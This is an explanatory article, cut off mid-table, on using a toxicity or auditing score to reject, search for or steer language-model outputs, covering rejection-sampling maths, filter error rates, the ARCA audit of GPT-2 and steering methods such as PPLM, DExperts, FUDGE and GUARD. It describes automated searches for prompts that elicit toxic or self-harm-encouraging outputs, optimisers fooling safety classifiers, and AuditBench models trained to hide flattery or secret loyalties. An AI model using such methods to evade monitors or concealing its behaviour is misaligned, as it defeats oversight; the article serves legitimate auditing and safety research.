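# Using an auditing score to reject a model's outputs instead of steering or searching with it

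## Searching, rejecting and steering with the same score

An auditing objective is a function that scores a language model's output for some behaviour, usually an unwanted one such as toxicity. A high score means the behaviour seems to be present. A developer can use this function to search for prompts that bring the behaviour out, to reject bad outputs as the model produces them, or to steer the model by changing its probabilities so that bad outputs become rarer. Rejecting is in some ways the easiest option because it needs no training and no access to the inside of the model. It also goes wrong in ways that are easy to overlook, mostly because an output's toxicity score can differ from how toxic it actually is.

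Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to a polite answer on one run and an insult on the next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the draws gives the probability of the complete output o given the prompt x, written p(o|x). *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) therefore defines a language model as a probability distribution over texts.

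The usual symbol for the auditing objective is φ(x, o), from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023). It takes the prompt x as well as the output o because the same words can be harmless after one prompt and vile after another. For example, "Yes, all of them" is harmless when the question is whether to book the remaining theatre tickets, but vile when the question is whether to kill a group of prisoners.

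For toxicity, researchers have mostly taken their score from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw describes toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and "likely to make people leave a discussion". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Perspective scores a short text in isolation, so many toxicity scores ignore the prompt, which φ is supposed to take into account.

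To turn a score into a decision, we need a threshold, τ, above which a sample counts as showing the behaviour. Choosing τ is difficult. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments in ordinary traffic are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers picked their thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. The meaning of a fixed threshold can also change over time. Jigsaw retrained its model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

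### Three uses of one score

Searching means optimising the prompt, the output or both until φ(x, o) is high. An auditor does this before release to look for failures that the developer can repair. If a result is a false alarm, the auditor loses only the time spent reading it.

Rejecting means sampling from the unchanged model and discarding samples according to their scores. It can be used to screen outputs, by discarding the high-scoring ones so that users receive only the rest, or to collect likely examples of the behaviour for an auditor, by discarding the low-scoring ones. Collecting takes many more samples for each output kept, since most outputs of a typical model are not toxic.

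Steering means changing the probabilities the model samples from. A developer can do this by training the model or by adjusting the probabilities of the next token while it runs.

People who train models often use "rejection sampling" to mean filtering a model's outputs and then training the model on the ones they kept, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the older and narrower sense, rejection sampling involves no training. Neither does best-of-n, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the best score.

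### How rejection sampling works

For screening, the procedure goes like this:

1. Draw a complete output o from the model, given the prompt x.
2. Compute φ(x, o).
3. If the score is below τ, deliver the output and stop.
4. Otherwise, throw the output away and go back to step 1 with the same prompt.

To collect outputs, step 3 keeps those that score τ or more. Either way, the model has to sample at random. If it always takes the most likely token, it will produce the same output on every try, so if φ rejects that output once, it will reject it every time.

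The idea of rejecting samples comes from statistics. John von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951) uses it, among other things, to get fair results from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, discard both tosses if they match, and otherwise keep the first.

It is easy to work out which distribution the accepted outputs follow. Let Z be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single sample passes. For a given prompt, that is the sum of p(o|x) over all outputs with φ(x, o) < τ. Now take one particular output o that passes. The chance that the first k − 1 tries all fail and try number k produces o is (1 − Z)^(k−1) · p(o|x). Adding this up over every possible k gives a geometric series, whose sum is p(o|x)/Z. Outputs that do not pass have probability zero. So the accepted outputs follow the distribution

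q(o|x) = p(o|x) · 1[φ(x, o) < τ] / Z

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. This is the original distribution with a piece cut out and the remainder scaled up to fill the gap.

Each try succeeds with probability Z, so the expected number of tries is 1/Z. The program needs two tries on average if half of all samples pass, and a million if one in a million passes. An unlucky run can take much longer, because the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − Z)^k. A deployed system will normally stop after some number of tries and use a fallback, such as a refusal.

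The formula also shows how far screening moves the model from where it started. The standard measure is the KL divergence, which averages ln(q/p), the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, over the new distribution. Every accepted output has the same ratio, 1/Z, so the average is trivial to take:

KL(q‖p) = ln(1/Z) = −ln Z

The KL divergence of q, the distribution of accepted outputs, from the original model is close to zero if nearly everything passes. Each halving of the acceptance rate adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that q is closer to the original model in KL divergence than any other distribution that gives no probability to rejected outputs.

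### Why rejection is attractive

Rejection needs only samples and scores, so a company that rents a model through an API can screen its outputs without access to its weights. The company can change the threshold without retraining the model, and can remove the filter to get the model's original outputs back.

Rejection also preserves the relative probabilities of the outputs it accepts. If a model is three times as likely to answer with a joke as with a recipe, and both pass, the joke is still three times as likely after screening. Lipkin and colleagues point out that only conditioning, which rejection sampling carries out, has this property. A developer who likes the model apart from its toxic outputs would want this property.

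Rejection wastes computation, because every discarded sample takes a full run of the model and a run of the scoring function. This is usually acceptable when screening an ordinary model's text for toxicity, since most samples pass, but other filters are far stricter. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) study tasks whose outputs must follow formal rules, such as the grammar of a programming language, and report that fewer than 1% of samples pass in many such domains. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) adds that there is no guaranteed limit on how many samples a program must reject before one satisfies the rules.

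### How steering differs

Steering replaces the hard cut with a gradual one. In its ideal form, the steered model follows the distribution

s(o|x) = p(o|x) · exp(−βφ(x, o)) / Z′

where β sets the strength of the steering and Z′ again makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is more than a convenient choice. A common way of training language models rewards them for good scores and penalises them, by KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives a distribution of this form as the best possible result of such training. To match it to the formula above, take −φ as the reward and 1/β as the weight of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) writes the same result prompt by prompt, with a separate normalising constant for each.

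For example, if τ is 0.5, β is 5 and three outputs score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, rejection removes the output at 0.9 and leaves the other two in their original proportion. Steering keeps all three but makes the output at 0.9 rare by multiplying its weight by about 0.01. It also shifts the balance between the other two by a factor of about 4.5 in favour of the output at 0.1. If φ gives 0.4 to blunt but acceptable answers, steering will make the model less blunt, whether or not anyone wanted that.

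If the score is a yes or no, increasing β brings the steered distribution closer to the screened one, as Dymetman shows (his β is the inverse of the one here). With a graded score, the steered distribution instead concentrates on the outputs with the lowest scores as β grows.

Sampling from the steered distribution is the hard part, because the model has to choose each token before the output is finished, but φ applies only to finished outputs. To steer exactly, a program would need the average of exp(−βφ) over all possible continuations of the text after each candidate token. There are far too many continuations to add up, so practical methods estimate that average from the unfinished text at each token, which can distort the distribution over whole outputs.

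This difficulty is partly inherent. The screened distribution q is simpler than the steered one because it depends only on whether an output passes. Even so, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that, unless P = NP (which is conjectured to be false), there are models and filters for which no efficient token-by-token model can match q exactly. Drawing outputs and discarding those that fail, however, gives exact samples from q. The same loop can sample exactly from the steered distribution if φ is never negative, by keeping each output with probability exp(−βφ). This takes 1/Z′ tries on average, so the amount of computation is again a problem.

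### A worked example of screening

The formulas above guarantee that accepted outputs score below τ, but those outputs could still be harmful. A false positive is a sample that scores high without showing the behaviour, and a false negative is one that shows the behaviour but scores low.

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 2% are toxic. The filter catches 90% of the toxic outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest.

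| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Filtering lowers the toxic share of what readers receive from 2% to about 0.21%. The acceptance rate is 0.933, so a system that redraws rejected outputs needs only about 1.07 tries for each one it delivers, and the KL divergence is low, at about 0.07. But 4,900 of the 6,700 rejected outputs, or 73%, were harmless. The KL divergence doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the fraction of outputs the filter removes. A score that rejected an entirely different 6.7% would give the same divergence.

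This happens because the 5% error rate applies to 98,000 outputs, while the 90% success rate applies to only 2,000. This base-rate problem makes test results look better than they should. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial filter for harmful messages on synthetic cases, about half of them harmful. For English messages that try to manipulate someone into giving up information or access, the filter caught 92.5% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, close to the rates in the example above. On that balanced test, 95.7% of its flags were right. If only 1% of messages were harmful, about 18% of its flags would be right at the same rates. Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for sampling error, is 8.3%.

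Real posts show a similar drop. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*) gave four AI models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and compared their decisions with human judgments. Among 1,000 randomly chosen posts, people judged 2.7% unsafe, and 31% to 55% of flags were right, depending on the model. Among 1,000 posts Bluesky had already labelled, 83.7% were unsafe, and 87% or 88% of flags were right. The base rate probably does not explain the whole difference, because the models also caught a larger share of the unsafe posts in the labelled set, which suggests that those posts were easier to recognise.

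Raising the threshold τ reduces false positives but lets more toxic outputs through. Suppose a higher τ cuts false positives to 0.5% of harmless outputs, but the filter now catches only 60% of the toxic ones. It then rejects 1,690 outputs, of which only 29% are harmless, but 800 toxic outputs get through, four times as many as before. Some existing filters miss a similar share of harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (2026) finds that models built for moderation raise fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose ones, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, miss 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. Many of ShieldGemma's misses occur because its policy covers only four types of harm.

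The toxic share of what users receive also depends on what the system does after a rejection. The 0.21% figure holds if the system drops rejected outputs, or if every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that all the toxic outputs come from 4% of the prompts, each of which produces a toxic output half the time. If the system redraws until an output passes, each redraw on those prompts is another chance for a toxic output to get past the filter, and the toxic share rises to about 0.38%. In the extreme case, 2% of prompts produce only toxic outputs. Redrawing then delivers a toxic output for each of them, so the toxic share is 2%, the same as with no filter.

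Neither pile is a fair sample of toxic or harmless text. The rejected pile is mostly harmless, and its 1,800 toxic outputs are of the kinds that φ detects. The accepted pile is nearly all harmless, but it lacks the harmless outputs that resemble toxic ones, and its 200 toxic outputs are of the kinds that φ misses. *Safety-Flag* gives an example of each error. One moderation model flags a harmless personal disclosure, while another passes the slur-free claim that disabled children do not belong in public schools.

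Errors like these tend to cluster. In Tuzhykov's test, the filter caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm sent without the settings the service offers for such reports. Its false positives were mostly harmless messages that reused most of the wording of a harmful one, and it flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. A filter's error rate on average text is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on borderline text.

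The rejected pile is still useful for collecting toxic outputs, since about one in four outputs in it is toxic, compared with one in fifty unfiltered outputs. But an auditor who used the pile's size to estimate how often the model's outputs are toxic would get 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The pile also leaves out the 200 toxic outputs that went to users.

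## The 2023 audit of GPT-2 that set searching against rejecting

Jones and colleagues introduced the auditing objective φ in a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023, where they also gave reasons for not using it to reject outputs. They wanted to find a language model's failures before its release, and they tested their method on two models that anyone could download, the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

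The 2023 audit used search because some failures are too rare or strange for a person to think of. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack Obama is a legalized unborn" with "child murderer". An optimiser might find that prompt, which hardly any human tester would try.

### The optimisation problem

Jones and colleagues look for a prompt x and an output o that solve

maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

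where f(x) is the model's greedy completion of x, meaning the output it gives when it takes the most likely token at every step. Without this constraint, the optimiser could return any toxic sentence, including ones the model would never write.

The auditor chooses φ to suit the behaviour. To find prompts that lead to a particular output o*, the auditor sets φ to 1 if o = o* and 0 otherwise. To find unprovoked insults about a celebrity, the auditor uses a φ that adds up scores for whether the prompt starts with the celebrity's name, whether the prompt is non-toxic, and whether the output is toxic. Auditing for a new behaviour requires only a new φ, whereas some earlier methods needed new templates or a newly trained model.

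Solving the problem directly is difficult. Few prompts lead to the behaviour, and a pair either meets the constraint or doesn't, so the optimiser cannot tell whether it is getting closer. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a term that rewards likely outputs:

maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x)

where λ sets how much the probability counts. A likely output is not always the greedy completion, but it has to be once p(o|x) is above one half. Since no token's probability can exceed 1, each must then be above one half too, and a token with more than half of the probability must be the most likely one. In practice, the constraint often held at much lower probabilities.

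The prompt already determines its greedy completion, but optimising over the output o as well lets the optimiser move o directly towards a toxic phrase and search for an innocent prompt that leads to it. If it could edit only the prompt, it would have to influence the output indirectly.

### How ARCA works

The algorithm's name is ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. Coordinate ascent means improving one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and here the variables are tokens. ARCA starts from a random prompt and a random output, then goes through the positions in turn:

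1. Estimate the objective for every token that could go in this position.
2. Take the 32 tokens with the highest estimates and compute the objective exactly for each.
3. Put the best one in the position.
4. If o is now the greedy completion of x and φ(x, o) is above τ, stop. Otherwise, go on to the next position.

ARCA gives up after 50 passes through the whole text.

The estimates in step 1 make the search affordable. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and an exact calculation would need a run of the model for each. Suppose ARCA is choosing a token v for position i of an output with n tokens. The log-probability of the output splits into two parts:

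log p(o₁…oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁…oₙ | x, o₁…oᵢ₋₁, v)

The first part is the log-probability of the output up to and including v. ARCA computes it exactly for every candidate at once, because a single run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The second part is the log-probability of the rest of the output given v. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for each candidate, so ARCA uses a linear function to approximate it together with φ.

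ARCA quickly estimates how well a candidate token would score by using its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. The gradient shows how the score changes as those numbers change, and ARCA multiplies it by the candidate's embedding to get the estimate. Because a gradient is only reliable close to the token where ARCA computes it, ARCA averages the gradients at 32 random tokens.

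Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with two existing optimisers, AutoPrompt and GBDA. AutoPrompt also changes one token at a time, but it approximates the whole objective with a single gradient at the current token. This loses the first part of the formula, because the gradient at an output token only reflects its effect on later tokens. The last output token has no later tokens to affect, so the gradient of the log-probability there is zero. GBDA instead optimises a probability distribution over tokens at every position, then selects the most likely token in each.

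### Toxic comments and senators

The first experiment fixed an output and searched for a prompt that would make the model produce it. The outputs were short comments from CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles, and at least half of the annotators had rated each one toxic. There were 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. Prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share any with the output, since a model will easily repeat an insult that is already in the prompt. Each optimiser ran five times on each comment.

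On the three-token comments, all three optimisers failed more than half the time. Some of these comments may have no prompt that leads to them, so Jones and colleagues also calculated a normalised success rate, which counts only the comments that at least one run of any optimiser reached.

A second experiment looked for prompts that lead to the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. In one version the prompt could contain any tokens, and in the other only lower-case ones.

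| Task | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic comments, GPT-2 (normalised) | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Senators, any prompt, GPT-2 | 72% | 58% | at most 5% |
| Senators, lower-case prompt, GPT-2 | 55% | 30% | at most 5% |
| Senators, any prompt, GPT-J | 58% | 50% | at most 5% |
| Senators, lower-case prompt, GPT-J | 41% | 26% | at most 5% |

ARCA clearly beats the other methods here. But the 58% in the first row leaves out comments for which a prompt exists and every run missed it, so it is not the chance that ARCA finds a failure that exists.

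The senator prompts also exposed factual mistakes. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held that office. The objective required only a senator's name, so a person had to read the results to notice the errors.

Many other prompts were gibberish. Jones and colleagues got more readable ones by rewarding natural wording and by fixing the first few words, for example to "She said". They also took 100 of the prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic comments and tried them on the much larger GPT-3, where about 20 produced toxic text. An auditor who cannot see inside a large model could therefore search a small one and try the resulting prompts on the large one, though most would not work there.

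### A toxicity classifier that the optimiser fooled

In the experiments so far, φ only had to check whether the output matched a given text. The third task, "surprise toxicity", was to find a harmless prompt that leads to a toxic output, with neither fixed in advance, so φ had to measure toxicity. When Jones and colleagues used neural classifiers as φ, the optimiser returned texts that scored high without showing the behaviour the classifier was meant to detect. This is probably because such classifiers learn from ordinary text, so their scores for odd strings of tokens are partly arbitrary. Some of those strings score high by accident, and an optimiser is good at finding them.

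They switched to a simpler, word-level score. A classifier rates each token on its own, giving a probability t that it is toxic, and the objective adds up the logarithms:

φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − t(xᵢ)) + Σ log t(oᵢ)

The first sum runs over the prompt and the second over the output. A pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a t below 0.01 and at least one output token had a t above 0.5. ARCA reliably found such pairs in both models, while AutoPrompt never found one. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the part of ARCA's estimate that is computed exactly, which matters when the optimiser must also choose the output.

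The word-level score is harder to exploit because unusual combinations of words cannot raise it beyond what the words score separately. However, it makes mistakes that a classifier that scores the whole sentence might avoid. The published list of toxic completions includes "black hole" and "bull elephant", presumably because one word in each scores as toxic out of context. Ignoring the prompt causes similar mistakes. In the first experiment, completing "guinea" with "pig" counted as a success because annotators had rated "pig" toxic as a comment.

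These mistakes hardly matter in an audit, because someone reads the list and crosses out false positives such as "black hole." A filter that used the same score could block an answer about astronomy without anyone checking it first.

### Four arguments against rejecting

In an appendix to the paper, "Discussion on rejecting high-objective samples", Jones and colleagues call rejection a natural proposal, then give four arguments for auditing instead: the auditing score φ has false positives, some systems cannot withhold an output, scoring slows down every answer, and φ may detect only some instances of a failure.

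A filter acts on every output, so each false positive denies a user a good answer. Some groups, such as speakers of minority dialects, may lose more good answers than others. Jones and colleagues say that generating false positives in an audit is fine "provided we also uncover problematic examples".

The argument favours searching only if the auditor has a score that stays reliable under optimisation, which is harder to get than it sounds. An optimiser looks for texts where φ is high for any reason, including a mistake in φ, so searching needs a much more robust score than filtering does. A filter scores only what the model produces for its users, where strange strings that happen to fool a classifier should be rare. A neural classifier that is useless for searching may still be a decent filter.

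The argument about withholding outputs concerns systems such as robots and cars. A model that instructs a moving vehicle may have to keep giving instructions, so rejecting a bad one is not enough. This is a good reason not to rely on rejection in such systems, but a weak one for a chatbot, which can usually refuse. A list of failures doesn't give the vehicle a better instruction either, and the developer has to repair the model to get one.

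A developer runs an audit before release, whereas a filter has to score every output for as long as the system runs. That extra computation matters if φ is itself a large language model, but much less for the word-level score, which only looks up stored numbers. Searching also takes time. ARCA needed an average of 11.5 seconds on one graphics processor to find a prompt for a three-token comment. The developer avoids the computation of filtering only if the repaired model is good enough to run without a filter.

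The most interesting of the four arguments is that a score with partial coverage can do more good in an audit than in a filter. Suppose a model tends to insult people who mention losing their job, and φ gives a high score to 60% of the insults. A filter stops those and lets the other 40% through. An auditor needs only a few examples from the 60% to notice the problem. If the developer then removes the tendency, all the insults disappear, including those φ would have missed. The score still has to detect some of the insults, because a search for high scores is unlikely to find a failure that always scores low.

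### Whether repairs hold

This last argument assumes that repairing the model also prevents failures the auditor did not find. Jones and colleagues did not test that, since their experiments stopped at listing failures. If training on a few insults only teaches the model to avoid very similar ones, the repair may stop fewer insults than the filter, which stops every new insult that scores high.

Some repairs work. *ASTPrompter* (2024) describes training an attacker to draw toxic text out of a language model, then using the resulting conversations as negative examples in further training. The model then produced toxic text less often. Tseng, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, reports a less encouraging result for KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human but loses to some simple adversarial strategies. The defences included training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds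 of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attacks aimed at the defended program. This test is harsher than everyday use, because most users are not trying to make a model fail. A repair might therefore reduce accidental failures even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

For everyday use, the examples should also resemble what users write. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, observe that searching token by token tends to produce strings no user would type. They compared several ways of getting Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to encourage self-harm in simulated conversations, using the same amount of computation for each. An AI judge rated how strongly the behaviour appeared. Two token-level searches over the user's messages averaged 32% and 34%, while best-of-n, applied to whole conversations, averaged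 51%.

This comparison did not include ARCA, but the result weakens the case for searching rather than rejecting. Sampling and discarding can be the better way to find failures, apart from any use in filtering. Steering did better still, with the best method averaging 99.5%.

### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no failure, either the model has no such failure or the optimiser was too weak to find it. Jones and colleagues list certifying that a failure is absent as a problem they leave unsolved. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reports tests on GPT-2 where a solution was guaranteed to exist, and ARCA found one in only 11.1% of cases. The tests were harder than the tasks ARCA was designed for, but they show that failing to find a failure is weak evidence of safety.

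Newer kinds of audit also miss many hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might do better.

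At these rates, a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If the chance of a hidden behaviour is 50% before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance is still 39% after one chat-only run that finds nothing, and 30% after one such run with the best tool.

ARCA also misses some failures because it considers only greedy completions. Deployed models often sample at random, and as *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out, one safe output does not show how much probability the model gives to harmful ones. If a prompt leads to an insult 1% of the time, the insult is normally not the greedy completion, so ARCA will not return it. But if a million users send that prompt, about 10,000 will get the insult. A filter could stop it, because it scores the outputs the model actually produces.

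Conversely, a failure that ARCA finds may be rare in practice. If each of the three tokens in a greedy completion has a probability of 20%, random sampling produces that completion only 0.8% of the time.

Another approach is to estimate how likely a failure is instead of trying to rule it out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce that failure, then use the highest probabilities to predict the worst case among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

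### Searching and screening together

A developer can fix the failures that a search finds and still screen the fixed model's outputs. The search can also improve the filter. Skapars and Manino note that developers can use the examples it finds to train a behaviour out of the model or to strengthen a monitor meant to catch it.

How much it helps to combine a repair with the filter depends on which failures the repair removes. In the worked example of screening, the filter missed 200 of the 2,000 toxic outputs. If a repair halves every kind of toxic output equally, the filter misses 100, and the toxic share of what users receive falls from 0.21% to 0.11%. The filter still rejects about 5,000 harmless outputs.

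But an auditor who searches with the same φ that the filter uses will mostly find toxic outputs that φ detects. If the repair removes only outputs that φ detects, the filter catches 800 of the remaining 1,000, and the same 200 reach users as before. A developer who has two scores may therefore do better to search with one and filter with the other, provided they miss different toxic outputs.

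## Rejecting samples as a way of controlling what a model writes

Controllable generation means making a model's output have a chosen attribute, such as a formal style, a happy ending or a lack of insults. Jones and colleagues distinguish auditing from this field because an audit uncovers the behaviour of a fixed model, while controllable generation changes what the model writes. Screening keeps the model fixed, as an audit does, but changes the distribution of outputs that users receive, as controllable generation does.

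*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as sampling from p(o)·p(c|o), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here p(o) is the original model's probability for an output o, and p(c|o) is the probability that o has the attribute c. If the attribute is simply present or absent, p(c|o) is 1 or 0, and the result is the distribution q that rejection sampling produces, so rejection solves the problem exactly. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) acknowledges this but notes that rejection sampling can be very inefficient. Most early work steered the model token by token instead.

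### Four early steering methods

Dathathri and colleagues' method, PPLM, attaches a small attribute classifier to the model's internal activations. Before generating each token, it adjusts the activations several times in the direction that raises the classifier's score. This alone soon produces unrealistic text that scores well, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the original model.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) is more than 30 times faster because it doesn't change the activations. A smaller model predicts the next token twice, once as if the text had the attribute and once as if it had the opposite one. Comparing the two predictions gives, for each candidate token, the probability that the text so far would have the attribute with that token added. GeDi then favours the tokens that make this probability high.

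DExperts uses two small models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. It multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities the expert and anti-expert assign to that token, and α sets the strength. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared DExperts with the older methods on GPT-2, drawing 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, which was too slow for the full set). Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

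| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts (large) | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Liu and colleagues counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more. A filter with the same score and threshold would bring the middle column to zero by definition, though some of the accepted text could still be toxic. The filter would also take little extra computation. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 52% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws would mean that only about 3% of single continuations were toxic, so the filter would rarely need a second draw.

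Steering is more useful when acceptable outputs are rare. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to rhyme, keep the metre and finish a sentence. None of the lines GPT-2 wrote on its own met all three conditions, so a filter would have had nothing to accept. With their steering method, FUDGE, 44% of the lines did.

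FUDGE trains a classifier to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have a desired attribute. It then multiplies each candidate token's probability by this prediction. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would land on the tenth syllable. But the predictions are approximate, so FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute. Yang and Klein suggest that adding rejection would probably improve the results. At a success rate of 44%, rejection would take about 2.3 tries per line.

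### Why blocking words is different from rejecting outputs

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to block forbidden words by setting their probabilities to zero at each step and scaling up the rest. Every output then obeys the rule, and the program never has to start again. However, the outputs follow a different distribution from the one rejection gives.

Suppose a model writes two words. The first word is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The second word is acceptable 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

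| | Original model | Accepted by rejection | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with A | 90% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Begins with B | 10% | 90.9% | 10% |

With rejection, 0.9% of samples begin with A and pass, and 9% begin with B and pass. The program therefore accepts 9.9% of samples, and one in eleven of the accepted samples begins with A. Blocking leaves A at 90%, because A is not itself forbidden and the program has already chosen the first word by the time it blocks anything.

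Blocking avoids wasted samples, but it changes the model's output distribution more than rejection does. Each acceptable output that begins with A becomes 100 times as likely as before, while each one that begins with B becomes only 1.1 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is about 4.2, compared with 2.3 for rejection.

Kim and colleagues give a more natural example, a filter that forbids the word "malaria". Rejection makes openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" rarer, since the model often continues them with the forbidden word. Blocking leaves these openings as common as before and makes the model end them differently. A program can also force a word to appear by not letting the text end until it does. Kim and colleagues tested this and found it approximates the accepted outputs poorly. They had expected it to produce longer texts, because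 nothing encourages the model to use the word early.

FUDGE would match rejection exactly in the A/B example if its classifier gave the true chances of success, 1% after A and 90% after B. Multiplying these by the model's probabilities of starting with A and B, 90% and 10%, gives the same 1:10 ratio. But if the classifier put the chance after A at 5%, A would begin a third of the outputs instead of one in eleven.

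### GUARD

GUARD, which Kim and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, combines training with rejection. It first trains a model to produce acceptable outputs more often than the original does, then samples from that model and discards any outputs that fail the filter.

The ideal is again q, the distribution of outputs accepted from the original model. Training alone cannot reach it in general. Ordinary fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so a forbidden output always remains possible. By the theorem mentioned earlier, even a model that could assign tokens zero probability could not always match q efficiently.

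The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a filter that accepts only correct solutions. Checking a solution is quick, so the filter is efficient. Under q, a puzzle has a probability above zero only if it has a solution. If an efficient token-by-token model matched q, anyone could tell whether a puzzle was solvable by computing the probability of its text under the model. For the hardest puzzles of this kind, there is no quick way to tell unless P = NP.

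This result is about the worst case, and some filters are easy to match. If the text only has to start with a given phrase, a program can insert the phrase and let the model continue. Kim and colleagues know of few other such cases for neural language models.

#### What training does to cost and fidelity

Call the trained model r, its acceptance rate Z_r and the distribution of its accepted outputs r′. As with the original model and q, the probability of any acceptable output under r is Z_r times its probability under r′. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives the second main theorem:

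KL(q‖r) = KL(q‖r′) − ln Z_r

KL(q‖r) measures how far the trained model r is from the ideal q. It is the sum of KL(q‖r′), the distortion that remains after rejection, and −ln Z_r, which grows with the average number of tries GUARD needs, 1/Z_r. Neither term can be negative, so making KL(q‖r) small keeps both the distortion and the number of tries small.

In the A/B example, sampling from the original model gives no distortion, and −ln Z_r is 2.31. Suppose that training changes only the probabilities of the first word, so that r begins with A 20% of the time. The acceptance rate rises from 9.9% to 72.2%, and the average number of tries falls from ten to 1.4. But A now begins only 0.3% of the accepted outputs, when it should begin 9.1%. KL(q‖r) falls from 2.31 to 0.56, of which 0.23 is distortion and 0.33 is −ln Z_r.

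A developer who looks only at the acceptance rate would miss this. Prompting has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues asked the model for the attribute, the acceptance rate rose without any training, but the outputs were far from q. They also tried fine-tuning on samples that had passed the filter, which works poorly when hardly any pass.

The recommended method, distributional policy gradient, draws samples from r during training and uses those that pass to reduce KL(q‖r). As r improves, more samples pass and the training signal gets stronger. Starting from the prompted model avoids a slow first stage in which almost all samples fail.

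#### The experiments

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, a small open model, wrote 30 tokens from scratch, and the filter accepted only texts containing "amazing". In the second, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories continued a gloomy two-sentence opening, and the last sentence had to score above 0.98 on a positive-sentiment classifier.

| Task | Accepted from the original model | Accepted from the trained model | Average tries, before and after |
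|---|---|---|---|
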